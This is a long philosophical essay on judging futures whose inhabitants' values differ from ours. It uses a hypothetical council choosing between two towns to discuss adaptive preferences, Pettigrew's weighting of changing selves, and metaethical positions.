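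Even then, the council might be able to judge parts of a future. Fogelin says that each person takes part in many overlapping forms of life. A man who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the Second Coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases, and it would be silly to ignore his advice about them. In the same way, the council can judge the drains of the Open future by whether they carry away sewage, a test that people there would also use.

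Other parts of a future are harder to judge separately. Virmajoki argues that what people fail to conceive at one level of science affects the other levels, since theories, models and methods depend on one another. Similarly, an unlocked front door might be a sign of carelessness in the present town but a basic courtesy in the Open future, so the council could misjudge it by considering it in isolation. Before judging any part of a future, the council has to ask whether its verdict depends on the values that have changed.

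The more closely the parts of people's lives are connected, the fewer of them pass that test. Taylor points out that a modern violinist who could no longer perform could still be a good parent or a loyal friend. Among the Crow, children got their names from warriors' exploits, women won honour through their husbands' deeds, and people prayed mainly for success in war, so the end of war changed nearly everything else. If being known mattered to people in the Open future mainly at mealtimes, the council could judge most of their town. If they had built medicine, friendship and childhood around it, the council could still inspect the drains but would have trouble judging the hospital.

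## Could the approval of future people settle the question?

If the council can't judge the hospital in the Open future, it could leave the judgment to the people who will use it. They will have grown up with the concepts the council lacks. The council could judge the whole town the same way, and count a future as desirable if the people living in it would endorse it.

The proposal to judge a future by its inhabitants' approval is attractive because it treats them with respect. It would be presumptuous to tell healthy, well-informed people who love their town that nobody should have built it. The proposal also explains why a bandstand would be a kind gift to great-grandchildren who love brass bands, and it avoids judging the future by present values, which Virmajoki found arrogant.

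Suppose the council could have built a different town, and the residents know what it would have been like. They vote in secret, so that nobody approves just because the neighbours do. They endorse their own town if they rate it above the other one, rather than merely putting up with it.

### Two towns that approve of themselves

People in the Guarded future prefer their town by 6.4 to 4.8 when they use their own weights, and people in the Open future prefer theirs by 6.9 to 5.2. Both futures are self-ratifying, meaning that their inhabitants approve of them by values they acquired from living there. Residents would vote for whichever town the council built, so their vote can't help the council choose between the two.

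In *Future of Values. Some reflections*, Virmajoki argues that nobody can steer towards a future on the grounds that later generations will find it desirable, because what they find desirable "depends on the very decision we make". Their approval therefore cannot give a council an independent opinion of its decision.

If the council went by how strongly each group approves, preferring 6.9 to 6.4, it would favour narrow values that happen to suit the place. Each total is a weighted average, so people can raise their town's total by giving more weight to whatever the town does best. If the council brought children up to value only care, they would give the Open future a 9. The council would therefore have a reason to narrow people's values further.

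Virmajoki's worst case is a society that steers into a moral catastrophe while changing its values, so that its later members judge the catastrophe morally perfect. Suppose the town leaves its wells poisoned to save money and teaches its children that dying at forty is noble. If the children grow up believing this, the proposal implies that the council treated them well.

A defender of the proposal could deny that this future is a catastrophe if nobody living in it thinks so. Virmajoki does assume a standpoint from which that future is bad, and the defender can ask why that standpoint should count. But the defender must then accept that a thorough enough upbringing could make almost any outcome desirable. For example, the council could do right by its descendants by changing the school lessons instead of cleaning the wells, which would cost less. The defender can accept this without contradiction,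 but most people would rather give up the proposal.

### Plastic trees

Environmental writers debated a real version of this problem in the 1970s. In 1973, Martin Krieger published "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" in *Science*. According to Cameron's *What is wrong with plastic trees?* (2007), Krieger started from a conflict between two ways of protecting nature. Conservationists wanted to get the best balance of benefits and costs from nature over time, while preservationists wanted to protect wilderness whatever present and future generations had to give up for it.

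Krieger pointed out that people learn to want rare environments, partly from advertising. He thought public policy could influence this learning so that people came to want environments that were cheap to provide. Artificial prairies and wildernesses already existed, and he saw no reason for visitors to find them unsatisfactory. By the same reasoning, the council could find out which town costs less and bring up the children to like it.

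Krieger was right that people learn to love wilderness, and this makes his argument harder to answer. If we dismiss a taste for plastic trees because somebody taught it, we may have to dismiss a taste for redwoods too. The council's love of privacy also has historical causes. Almost everyone learned their values from somebody, so having a cause can't be enough to discredit a value.

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He objected to policy analysis that takes people's wants as given and looks for the best way to satisfy them, because decisions about the environment also shape what people want and what kind of people they become. He concluded that human wants could not be the only basis of environmental law, and suggested that people might have obligations to nature itself. Someone who accepts such obligations has a reason to keep the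 redwoods that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, though people who had grown up happily among plastic trees might not accept that reason.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff answered with satire in *On Preserving the Natural Environment* (1974). He agreed that if trees matter only for the benefits they bring people, nothing is wrong with plastic ones. The government could then cut down Sequoia National Park, plant soybeans there and put up plastic redwoods near Disneyland, where more tourists would see them. Sagoff took this as a reason to reject the argument from benefits.

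One of Krieger's examples, from a newspaper, is a man in Oklahoma City who got tired of watering his lawn and spent $7,000 on artificial turf and shrubs. His neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought left his lawn the only green one. His approval of the turf raises no special difficulty, because he wanted a green lawn with little work both before and after he bought it. Krieger, however, was proposing to change what people want from a landscape.

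Sagoff considered whether beauty could justify keeping real trees. He argued that it can't if beauty matters only because it gives people pleasure, since pleasure doesn't justify what people do. Whether the pleasure is justified depends on what they are doing. His example was public hangings, which crowds used to enjoy. Even if the prisoner deserves his punishment and prefers to die in public, Sagoff found the crowd's pleasure contemptible.

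Sagoff went too far in calling pleasure itself contemptible, since none of his examples shows anything wrong with enjoying a brass band. He needed only the weaker claim that enjoyment alone doesn't make something good, which the example of the hangings supports. That claim also explains why the council need not build a square for people who will enjoy humiliating strangers.

Sagoff's principle is less helpful in choosing between the two towns, because both sides could follow it and still disagree about which activities justify the pleasure people take in them. The council could say that the comfort people take in the Open future is worthless because it depends on intruding on others, while people in that future could say the same of the pleasure of an evening behind a locked door because it depends on ignoring other people.

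In a later book, *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Sagoff applied the point to future generations. If we bring up people coarse enough to like a junkyard, they won't complain about living in one, but he thought such a future would still be tragic. Economists who looked only at whether people got what they wanted could find nothing wrong with it.

### Wants that adjust to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if they have already limited those wants to what the society allows.

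Suppose a woman in the Open future used to long for an evening alone. She never got one, and after some years she stopped wanting one. She now sincerely votes for the town. Her vote is poor evidence that the town is good for her, because she would probably have come to vote this way even if it were bad for her.

Elster did not object to every adjustment. He contrasted the fox, which changes its mind without noticing, with people who deliberately shape their own desires. For example, a runner who has injured her knee may decide to learn to love swimming. She knows what she is doing and why, and she does not need to persuade herself that running was never any good.

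The idea of adaptive preferences works best for people who once wanted something else. The woman's great-grandchildren never longed for an evening alone, so they have no earlier wish to compare with their present one. The council could say that they would have wanted privacy if they had grown up with it. That is probably true, but people in the Guarded future would also have wanted constant company if they had grown up with it. Perhaps they prize their locked doors partly because nobody has ever come to help without being asked. So if adjusting to what is available discredits people's approval, it does so in both towns.

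### Being glad afterwards

People may have good reasons to approve of a choice afterwards, but their approval may not be a reason to make it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made this point in a 2009 article on what she called "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In one of her cases, the parents of a deaf baby can choose a treatment that would let him hear. They know that if they refuse, he will have a good life as a deaf man, and deafness will be an important part of who he is. They will love him as he is and be glad they refused, but Harman argues that they still shouldn't refuse.

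The parents' later gladness would come from their love for a particular person, who would have turned out differently if he had been able to hear. It would not be a mistake or the result of manipulation. But it would depend on an attachment they don't yet have when they decide. If they chose the treatment, they would come to love the hearing man he became and be glad of that choice instead.

Harman took another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a child now instead of waiting until she can give a child a better start. If she goes ahead, she will love her child and won't wish she had waited, since a later child would have been somebody else, but that doesn't make having a child at fourteen a good idea.

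The same reasoning often works well in everyday life. A woman on a cold beach may tell herself that she will be glad if she goes for a swim. If she is right, she would also be a little sorry to have stayed on her towel. Her future approval favours the swim, whereas the parents would be glad whichever choice they made.

The council is in the parents' position if both of its towns are self-ratifying. Many people in the Open future will owe their marriages, their friendships and even their existence to the council's decision, because a different town would have brought different people together. A man there who says he is glad that the council built the town may mean that he is glad to have his daughter. He can reasonably be glad of that without judging whether open doors are better than locked ones.

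### When to ask

The answer the council gets will also depend on when it asks. David Collingridge described a general problem of timing, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have arranged so much of their lives around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

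In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek extended the dilemma to values. Early on, people don't know how a technology will affect the values they use to judge it. Later they can see its effects, but it has already changed those values. People could then find the technology harmless simply because they no longer mind what it does.

The two towns' scores show how this could happen. Suppose the council builds the Open future, and over the next sixty years the weight of privacy falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 while the town itself stays the same.

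| Years after building | Weight of privacy | Rating of the Guarded future | Rating of the Open future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

The townspeople would vote against the Open future after twenty years and for it after forty. Their opinion would change after about 29 years, when the weight they gave privacy fell below 5/11. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the town had been getting better for sixty years. Even if future people's approval makes a future desirable, the council would still have to decide which of these votes to count.

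Kudina and Verbeek looked for a way around the dilemma by studying a technology as it was being introduced. They read online comments about Google Glass, written when few people had worn a pair, and found that people were already working out what privacy meant around it. The council could do something similar by opening a trial street and listening to residents who still remember living behind locked doors and can compare the two. But these residents would be adults who had brought their values from elsewhere, and children born on the street might judge it quite differently.

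### A landscape of values

So far, each group has rated its own town highest, but people don't always think their own values are the best ones to have. An online essay, *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)*, treats all possible value systems as points in a space, with similar ones close together. Someone with any of these value systems can give each one, including her own, a number for how desirable it would be to have. The function f(A, B) is the rating that someone with value system A gives to value system B. If she could press a magic button to keep one of two value systems for good, she would pick the one she rated higher.

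A person's ratings change when her values change, because she then rates everything by her new values. She may also rate slightly different values above the ones she has now. For example, someone who eats meat may wish that she cared more about animals but find that she can't make herself care.

The essay describes two such hypothetical people, Leela and Morty, who both eat meat but would prefer to have a vegan's values. If they adopted those values, Leela would be pleased, but Morty would regret the change. For Leela, f rates the new values above the old ones both before and after the change, but for Morty it does so only before.

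A councillor could be in Leela's position. She may find her own attachment to privacy a little cold and wish she were more like the people in the Open future. If she would also be pleased after the change, she has better support for it than the approval of future people alone, because her present wish doesn't come from the values that the change would give her. But this is support only from her standpoint, and a neighbour who is happy with his attachment to privacy has no such reason to change.

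People can also approve of every step in a change without approving of the overall result. The essay describes value drift, in which a person makes many small changes that each seem neutral at the time but add up to a large one. Suppose each generation in the town gives up one more kind of lock, first on garden gates, then on front doors and finally on bedrooms. Each generation might consider its own step trivial, although the first would have been appalled at giving up bedroom locks.

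The essay calls a value system a stable point if every small change from it looks like a change for the worse. A society at such a point would not want to move, even if a much better value system lay further off, because it would have to pass through worse ones to get there. People at a stable point may therefore approve of their values partly because they have only compared them with similar ones.

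The model leaves out why people's values changed. Its author admits that it can describe only what abolishing slavery and brainwashing have in common, so explaining how they differ requires going beyond it. People who have come to hate slavery look back on the change with approval, and brainwashed people may do the same. Even if the council knew every rating in the landscape, it could not tell from the ratings alone whether the Open future was more like abolition or brainwashing.

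### What approval can still show

Approval of a future is more informative when people might not have approved. The council has so far assumed that each town will lead its residents to prefer its own way of life, but a town might fail to do this. Residents prefer the Guarded future only if they give privacy a weight above 5/11, so whether they prefer their own town's future depends on how far the town changes their weights.

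| Weight of privacy in the Guarded future | Weight of privacy in the Open future | Residents who prefer their own town |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Only those in the Guarded future |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Only those in the Open future |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Neither |

In the second row, people in the Open future have come to care less about privacy, but not enough to prefer their town to the Guarded future. They rate their town 5.5 and the Guarded future 6.0. Both the council and the inhabitants would regret building this town, which gives the council a good reason not to build it.

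In the third row, living behind locked doors has made people in the Guarded future lonely, and they rate the Open future higher than their own town. The residents would therefore prefer the Open future whichever town the council built. The circularity objection doesn't apply, because their verdict doesn't depend on the council's decision. The council would have to take this preference seriously, even though it prefers the Guarded future by its own weights. But it would not have to follow it, just as it would not have to build the square for great-grandchildren who were bound to enjoy humiliating strangers.

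In the last row, each group would rather live in the other town. Approval can't help the council choose between the two towns, but it does give the council a reason to look for a third plan.

The council can usually learn more from regret than from approval. People who grow up in a town learn to value what it offers, and if they hated it they would probably change it or leave. So most towns that last, good or bad, probably have residents who approve of them. Suppose inhabitants would approve of 90% of good futures and 80% of bad ones, and regret the rest, and that the council thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. Learning that the inhabitants will approve would raise the chance that the plan is good from 50% to only about 53%, while learning that they will regret it would raise the chance that the plan is bad to about 67%. These figures are invented, and to estimate real ones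 the council would need some idea of what makes a future good besides its inhabitants' approval.

Regret can mislead too. People in the Open future may long for a past that never existed, when everyone had a quiet house and nobody was lonely. Elster also considered whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain made people less satisfied because their wants grew faster than their means of meeting them. If so, their discontent would not show that they had been better off before, when they were too poor to imagine a different life.

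A resident's reasons for regret may be more useful to the council than the regret itself. Suppose a woman in the Open future complains that her brother lay ill for three days and nobody came. She is judging the town by its own values, and the council doesn't have to share those values to see that the town has failed by them. If she complains instead that she can never be alone, she may be one of the few people there who still value privacy. The council would sympathise with this complaint, but it would have done so before asking anyone.

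## Can present and future values be weighed against each other?

The council is still judging the Open future by present values if it heeds only the complaints it already sympathises with, but if it heeds only the residents' votes, the upbringing it gives them will decide the result. So it might try giving some weight to both present values and the residents' values. Philosophers have developed this idea most fully for one person whose values will change during her life.

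Bricker (1980) begins *Prudence* with something we might say of a man after his death, that he always acted to coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires as well as possible. This is hard if his idea of a good life at sixty contradicts the one he had at thirty.

### One person whose values will change

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind, and asks her to regard the man he would then be as a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he changes his mind and asks her to consent.

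Someone who has been made a promise can normally release the person who made it. But Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly believe that her husband cannot release her, because she made the promise to the young man he used to be, who in a sense no longer exists. On this way of speaking, a person's life can contain several successive selves. Two selves are closely connected if they share many memories, intentions and character traits, and when a great many of these connections are lost, that can be reason to speak of a new self.

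Parfit also thinks people should give priority to the ideals they hold now. He takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Parfit says that if the young man considers those later values worthless, it would be "clearly irrational" for him to give them as much weight as his present ones.

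A critic could call this arrogant, much as Virmajoki objected to judging the future by present values. Parfit takes the charge seriously, but argues that if the young man should doubt his present values because he has no special claim to be right, he should give equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is. The charge gives him no reason to favour his own later values over a stranger's.

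The Russian's wife seems right to keep her promise, perhaps because most readers prefer his early ideals. Suppose he had instead been a cruel young landlord who made her promise never to let him free the peasants from their debts, and had grown kinder with age. The same reasoning would require her to stop him from freeing them. This kind of promise protects whichever values came first, so the council would have to judge the merits of the values before binding its descendants with such a promise.

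The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can know enough about their future values to base choices on them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that people cannot properly imagine beforehand and that can change what they value. A childless woman could look up how satisfied parents are to predict how satisfied she would be. According to Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Paul objects that the woman would be deferring to other people's values instead of making the decision authentically her own. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become.

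Curiosity seems a reasonable basis for a choice about one's own life. It is a weaker basis for the council's choice, since most councillors would be dead before anyone had grown up in the Open future. The people who lived with the results would not be discovering a new way of life, because they would never have known another.

*Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Bykvist proposes judging each life by how the person would feel about it while leading it. Suppose the man would rate marriage at 4 out of 10 while married, and single life at 6 while single. By this rule he should stay single, even if as a bachelor he would rate marriage at 8, because the 8 is his opinion of a life he isn't leading.

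If we apply this rule to the towns, the Open future wins by 6.9 to 6.4, and the council's own rating of 4.8 doesn't count. But the council could still raise a town's rating by narrowing its children's values.

Letting changing desires decide what is good for someone raises a further problem. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that we risk incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Suppose a woman would like being married if she were married, but would like the idea of single life even more. If she were single, she would dislike it, but would dislike the idea of marriage even more. She would prefer single life in both cases, so it seems better for her. But she would like marriage if she were married and dislike single life if she were single, so marriage seems good for her and single life bad. These judgments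 conflict, because something bad for her can't be better for her than something good.

### Treating one life as a group

Pettigrew struggled for years to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew that parenthood might change his values. He proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves as members of a group, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. She gives each self's values some weight, then chooses the option with the highest expected total:

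V(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × Σᵢ αᵢUᵢ(x, s)

Here x is an option, and s is one way things might turn out, including how her values would develop. P(s | x) is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses x. Uᵢ(x, s) is the utility of that outcome for self i, or how strongly that self values it, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights may vary with s, but for each s they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the second sum is a weighted average.

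The formula uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew argues that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self uses her best estimate. But a future self could complain if the present self considered only her own values.

His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, because the police would give her little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their work. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more and would rate the job at 10. Her values would stay the same in conservation, so she would still rate that job at 5. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self the remaining 1 − α, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation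 job scores 5. She should then join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

This result depends heavily on the rating of 10. In Pettigrew's story, the police job would suit Aneri's new values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If her later self rated the police job at 5.5, she should join the police only if α were below 0.2.

Pettigrew defends averaging on the principle that a compromise should be no further from the parties' views than necessary. Suppose a mediator wants to combine the ratings of two groups. Present townspeople give the Guarded future 6.4 and the Open future 4.8, while people who hold the Open values give them 5.2 and 6.9. If the mediator plots each group's pair of ratings as a point on a graph, the weighted averages form the straight line between the two points. For any compromise off that line, such as 7 for both futures, there is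 a point on the line that is closer to both groups. This is a good reason to use a weighted average, but it doesn't help the mediator decide how much weight to give each group.

### How much weight should each self have?

Pettigrew thinks rationality imposes few rules on how people weigh their present and future selves. He doesn't require them to weigh all their selves equally, because doing so could leave them feeling alienated from their own decisions. Instead he recommends considering how closely the selves are connected, an idea he takes from Parfit.

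Some of these connections come from sacrifice. A girl might stay at home to study while her friends go bowling, so that she will have a choice of careers later. Pettigrew thinks her adult self can owe the girl's values some weight, even if she no longer shares them. Shared memories, beliefs or values can also connect selves. A person may therefore give more weight to a future self with similar values than to one with very different ones, though Pettigrew treats this as a consideration, not a strict rule.

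*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his view, adds that a person must give her future selves some weight because her decisions affect them. He accepts that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". This freedom may be welcome in a private decision, since two people with the same prospects can reasonably differ in how much they defer to their later selves. It is more of a problem for the council, whose choice of town can depend on the weights.

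### Weighing the two towns

Suppose the council gives present people's ratings a weight of a and future people's ratings a weight of 1 − a. The result depends partly on which values future people will have.

| Assumption about future people | Guarded future | Open future | Guarded future wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hold the Open values in either town | 6.4a + 5.2(1 − a) | 4.8a + 6.9(1 − a) | a is above about 0.52 |
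| Each town brings its own values | 6.4 | 4.8a + 6.9(1 − a) | a is above about 0.24 |
| Each town brings its own values, and the council multiplies the Open people's scores by 0.9 | 6.4 | 4.8a + 6.21(1 − a) | Always |

If values will change in the same way whatever the council builds, the council should choose the Open future unless it gives its own values slightly more than half the weight. If later values instead depend on which town is built, a much smaller weight on present values justifies the Guarded future, because nobody in that future, now or later, prefers the other town.

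The first case could also lead to expensive reversals. Suppose the present council sets a at 0.7 and builds the Guarded future. Sixty years later, a council that holds the Open values and favours them just as strongly would pull down the walls. The town would pay for two sets of buildings, though either council might have preferred to build once and spend the rest on care. Pettigrew accepts that weighting one's selves by their connections can lead to similar reversals, which leave a person worse off than another series of choices would have. He denies that this makes the person irrational, but the reversal would still waste the town's money.

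### Comparing the two scales

The council can reverse the result by multiplying the Open people's scores by 0.9, so it matters whether doing so is right. Their values can't settle this question, and the way decision theorists measure the strength of a preference helps explain why.

Suppose a woman would most like to spend next week by the sea and would least like to spend it in hospital. We ask her what chance of the seaside, with hospital as the alternative, would be exactly as good as a week at home for certain. If she says 70%, we place home 70% of the way up her scale. That is 7 if the scale runs from 0 to 10 and 6.3 if it runs from 0 to 9, but she would make the same choices between gambles either way. Pettigrew compares this with temperature, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Averaging two people's utilities without first putting them on the same scale makes no more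 sense than averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one.

Multiplying all the Open people's ratings by 0.9 would therefore leave their values unchanged. They would still prefer the same town, and that preference would be just as strong relative to their other preferences. A council that knew exactly how each group ranks outcomes and risks would still not know whether to use 6.9 or 6.21.

The two groups don't necessarily share a scale, even though all the scores run from 0 to 10 and each group's weights add up to 1. The council chose these conventions for convenience, and the weights don't show how strongly anyone feels. Two people could both give privacy 0.3 and care 0.7, even if one lies awake worrying about these things and the other hardly minds.

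Pettigrew considers several ways to put the values of one person's successive selves on a common scale. The simplest gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. But then a man could raise the score he gives lemon ice cream by imagining a torture worse than any he had considered before, since the new torture would become the 0 and everything between it and the best outcome would score higher. The council could change its ratings of the two towns in the same way by imagining a third town with poisoned wells.

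A second method, which the philosopher Jacob Ross suggested for comparing moral theories, is to find outcomes that have the same value on both scales. Perhaps Aneri likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much after joining the police as before. Pettigrew replies that she never gets ice cream without the rest of her life, and she now values every life in the police more than she did. At most, she could say that the difference between having chocolate and having vanilla matters as much to her as it used to. This would let us match the size of a point on her two scales, but not their zero points.

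If the same future people judge both towns, the scale's starting point doesn't matter, because taking one point off all their ratings lowers both towns' totals equally. But if each town would give its people different values, taking a point off the Open people's ratings lowers only the Open future's total. Their 6.9 becomes 5.9, and the Guarded future scores higher at every weight. So when the council's choice shapes people's values, it needs to know where the scale starts as well as the size of a point.

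Pettigrew's own solution relies on memory. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that she values a particular life in the police more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between that life and a slightly different one. With two suitable judgements like this, she could put her old and new ratings on the same scale. It seems reasonable to ask this of someone who remembers her old values well, but she has to decide whether to join before she can make the comparison.

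### When the change is deep

Aneri changes how she ranks conformity and self-direction, but she understands both throughout. People whose concepts or standards have changed may be unable to make the comparison Pettigrew asks for. Dreyfus's crusading vegetarian, who can no longer see why anyone would order a buffalo burger, could hardly judge how much less he wants one than he used to.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people compare lives through empathy. A woman who knows two friends well can ask whether she would rather be the first friend in one situation or the second friend in a different one. A councillor could similarly ask whether she would rather be a resident of the Guarded future or of the Open future. As Pettigrew reports, Paul denies that people can do this across a transformative change, even for their own future selves. If two councillors imagined both lives vividly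 but reached different answers, they would also need a way to decide whose answer set the scale for comparing them.

Deep change can also leave the council without ratings to weigh. Pettigrew concedes that his method can give different results for the same choice, depending on how finely the person describes the outcomes. He recommends describing them in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, but the council can't include a value that it has no word for.

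Suppose, as before, that people in the Open future give a weight of 0.4 to such a value. Their rating of their own town could then be anything from 4 to 8. If each town brings its own values, the Guarded future wins at a rating of 4 whatever weight, a, the council gives to present people, but at a rating of 8 it wins only when a is above 0.5. So even without the problem of scales, the council must give its own values more than half the weight to be sure that the Guarded future wins.

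Averaging is also difficult when one of the standards is a veto. The council rejects any town that scores below 3 for privacy, which rules out the Open future without giving it a rating to average. The council could replace the veto with a very low rating, such as −20, but then enough satisfaction among future people could outweigh it, and the council would have given up its standard to do the calculation.

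Giving people less weight the more their values differ from present ones can prejudge the comparison, though it might seem natural because Pettigrew lists shared values among the reasons for giving a self more weight. If future people will hold the Open values in either town, equal weights favour the Open future by 5.85 to 5.80. Reducing future people's weight by a tenth because their values differ would make the Guarded future win. If people with wholly different values got no weight, the council would never have to ask whether those values were better than its own.

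Parfit offers a reason not to give people less weight merely because they differ from us. He imagines that hypnosis could rid him of his laziness, untidiness and fear of flying, along with his memories of a wretched life. He would have fewer connections to the person who woke up, but he could welcome the change because he dislikes those features. So he thinks his relation to a later self depends both on how connected they are and on how good he finds that self's features. This view is more sensible than counting differences, but the person deciding still judges the features by her present values. A councillor who applied it to the Open future would already need to know whether losing the wish for privacy was good, like losing a fear of flying, or bad, like losing a friend.

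### From one life to a society

Part of the case for weighing one's future values also applies to a society. If Aneri's later self could complain that nobody considered her values, the townspeople's great-grandchildren could make the same complaint. Theirs would perhaps be stronger, since they took no part in the decision.

The case for giving closer selves more weight is less convincing when the later judges are other people. Pettigrew compares favouring near-future selves to wanting a close friend rather than a stranger to enjoy a rollercoaster ride. That preference is harmless, but a council that gave people weight according to how many memories its members shared with them would almost ignore the members' great-grandchildren, even in a decision that could poison their wells.

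It can also matter who bears a burden. Parfit asks whether we should impose a hardship on a child for a later benefit that goes either to the same child as an adult or to his younger brother. Most people think the hardship could be unfair only if the brother gets the benefit. Parfit thinks this difference matters less than they suppose, partly because a child may have few psychological connections to the adult he becomes. But few people would say it doesn't matter at all. If present townspeople gave up their privacy to make their descendants' lives warmer, the loss and the gain would fall to different people, and a weighted average would not show this.

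The council might count everyone equally, no matter when they live. Suppose the town has 1,000 people in each generation. If the council considers only the present generation and the next, a is 0.5, and the Guarded future wins if each town brings its own values. If the council considers ten generations, a falls to 0.1 and the Open future wins. The choice would depend on how far ahead the council looked, and a council that looked far enough would give its own values almost no weight.

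A society also lacks the shared memory that Aneri could use to compare her scales. Overlapping generations might partly make up for this. People who lived through the first twenty years of the change could compare their old and new values, and their children could do the same for the next twenty. But errors could build up. If each of three such comparisons could be wrong by up to 10% in either direction, the final multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 1.33. The Guarded future wins at every weight if the multiplier is below about 0.93, which is within that range, so the comparisons might not settle the choice even if they fixed where the scales start. The town could also make these comparisons only after building one of the towns it was choosing between.

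Governments face a smaller version of the problem when they encourage choices that will change people's values. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments may nudge people if the nudge leaves them better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that people may approve of such a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Officials could try to answer by weighing citizens' earlier values against their later ones. But they would be choosing weights for other people, whereas a woman deciding whether to have a child may choose her own. The council would have to justify its weights to both present and future townspeople, and each group could object that the other's values had been given too much weight.

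## Would moral truths remove the difficulty?

If one set of weights were correct, a group that objected to it would be mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be correct in this way, and what would make them so. This dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral judgements are about and whether anyone can know them to be true. In a guest blog post, the philosopher Regina Rini (2015) says that metaethics seems less remote from practical life "when we look to the moral future".

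### A correct answer that nobody can check

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, one of the two towns may be better even if everyone who lives there would prefer the other. Realists can also explain what is wrong with a town that leaves its wells poisoned and teaches its children that dying at forty is noble. Its people sincerely believe something false. The council would also not be arrogant to rely on its own values if those happened to be correct.

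But the council doesn't know whether they are. Suppose a reliable stranger says that one town really is better, and that its name is in an envelope that nobody can open. The councillors would learn that their question has an answer, but they would have no new reason to vote for either town. Asking the people of the Open future wouldn't help, because each side can explain away the other's opinion. The council thinks that people who have never been alone can't see the value of privacy, while those people think that anyone who has always had privacy can't see the value of being known.

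Many realists answer that people can discover moral truths by reasoning, much as they discover mathematical ones. Sharon Street challenges this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), arguing that evolution has strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their children. If that influence had nothing to do with moral truth, people's values would match the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who detected moral truths, but a simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants. Street doesn't think reasoning avoids the problem, because people reason about their values by testing them against other values, which evolution has also influenced.

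A realist can reply that eyesight also evolved, and we still trust it. But people can check their eyesight by reaching for a cup, and the two towns have no similar test for their moral beliefs that both would accept.

### Desirable by whose standards?

According to relativists, a future is desirable only relative to a standpoint. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), traces relativism to the Greek thinker Protagoras, who held that if a wind feels cold to one person and warm to another, it is cold for the first and warm for the second, and there is no further fact about whether the wind itself is cold or warm. In the same way, the Guarded future would be desirable by the council's standards, and the Open future by the standards of its residents.

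The council would then have two true statements but could build only one town. It could act on its own standards, since it is making the decision, or on the residents' standards, since they will live with the results. Relativism doesn't settle which, because any claim about which standards the council ought to use would itself be true only by some standards. Even if the council can't help acting on its own values, those values include some respect for what its descendants will want, and deciding to follow them doesn't settle how far that respect should go.

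The argument that relativism settles the matter by requiring tolerance is inconsistent. Its supporters claim that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that it is wrong to judge another society's values. But they use "wrong" in the conclusion as if it applied to every society, which their first claim rules out. In *Interlude: Relativism*, part of his 1972 book *Morality*, Williams called this "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". A councillor would make the same mistake if she argued that no values are better than any others, and that the council must therefore defer to its descendants.

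### What people would value under better conditions

Other philosophers tie value to people's attitudes but allow that those attitudes can be mistaken. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug doesn't value the drug. Conditions are ideal when people imagine as fully as possible what the thing would be like. On this account, the council could be wrong about the Open future because it has never properly imagined what it would be like to be looked after by a whole town.

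The result depends on who "we" are. If everyone, present and future, would value the same things under ideal conditions, the council's question would have one answer. Lewis allowed that people might differ, in which case "we" might mean only the speaker and people like her. He also considered tying value to the dispositions we actually have, so that privacy would still be a value even if people stopped being disposed to value it. But the people of the Open future could do the same with their own dispositions and say that being known was a value all along. Lewis thought this move made the worry harder to express but did not remove it.

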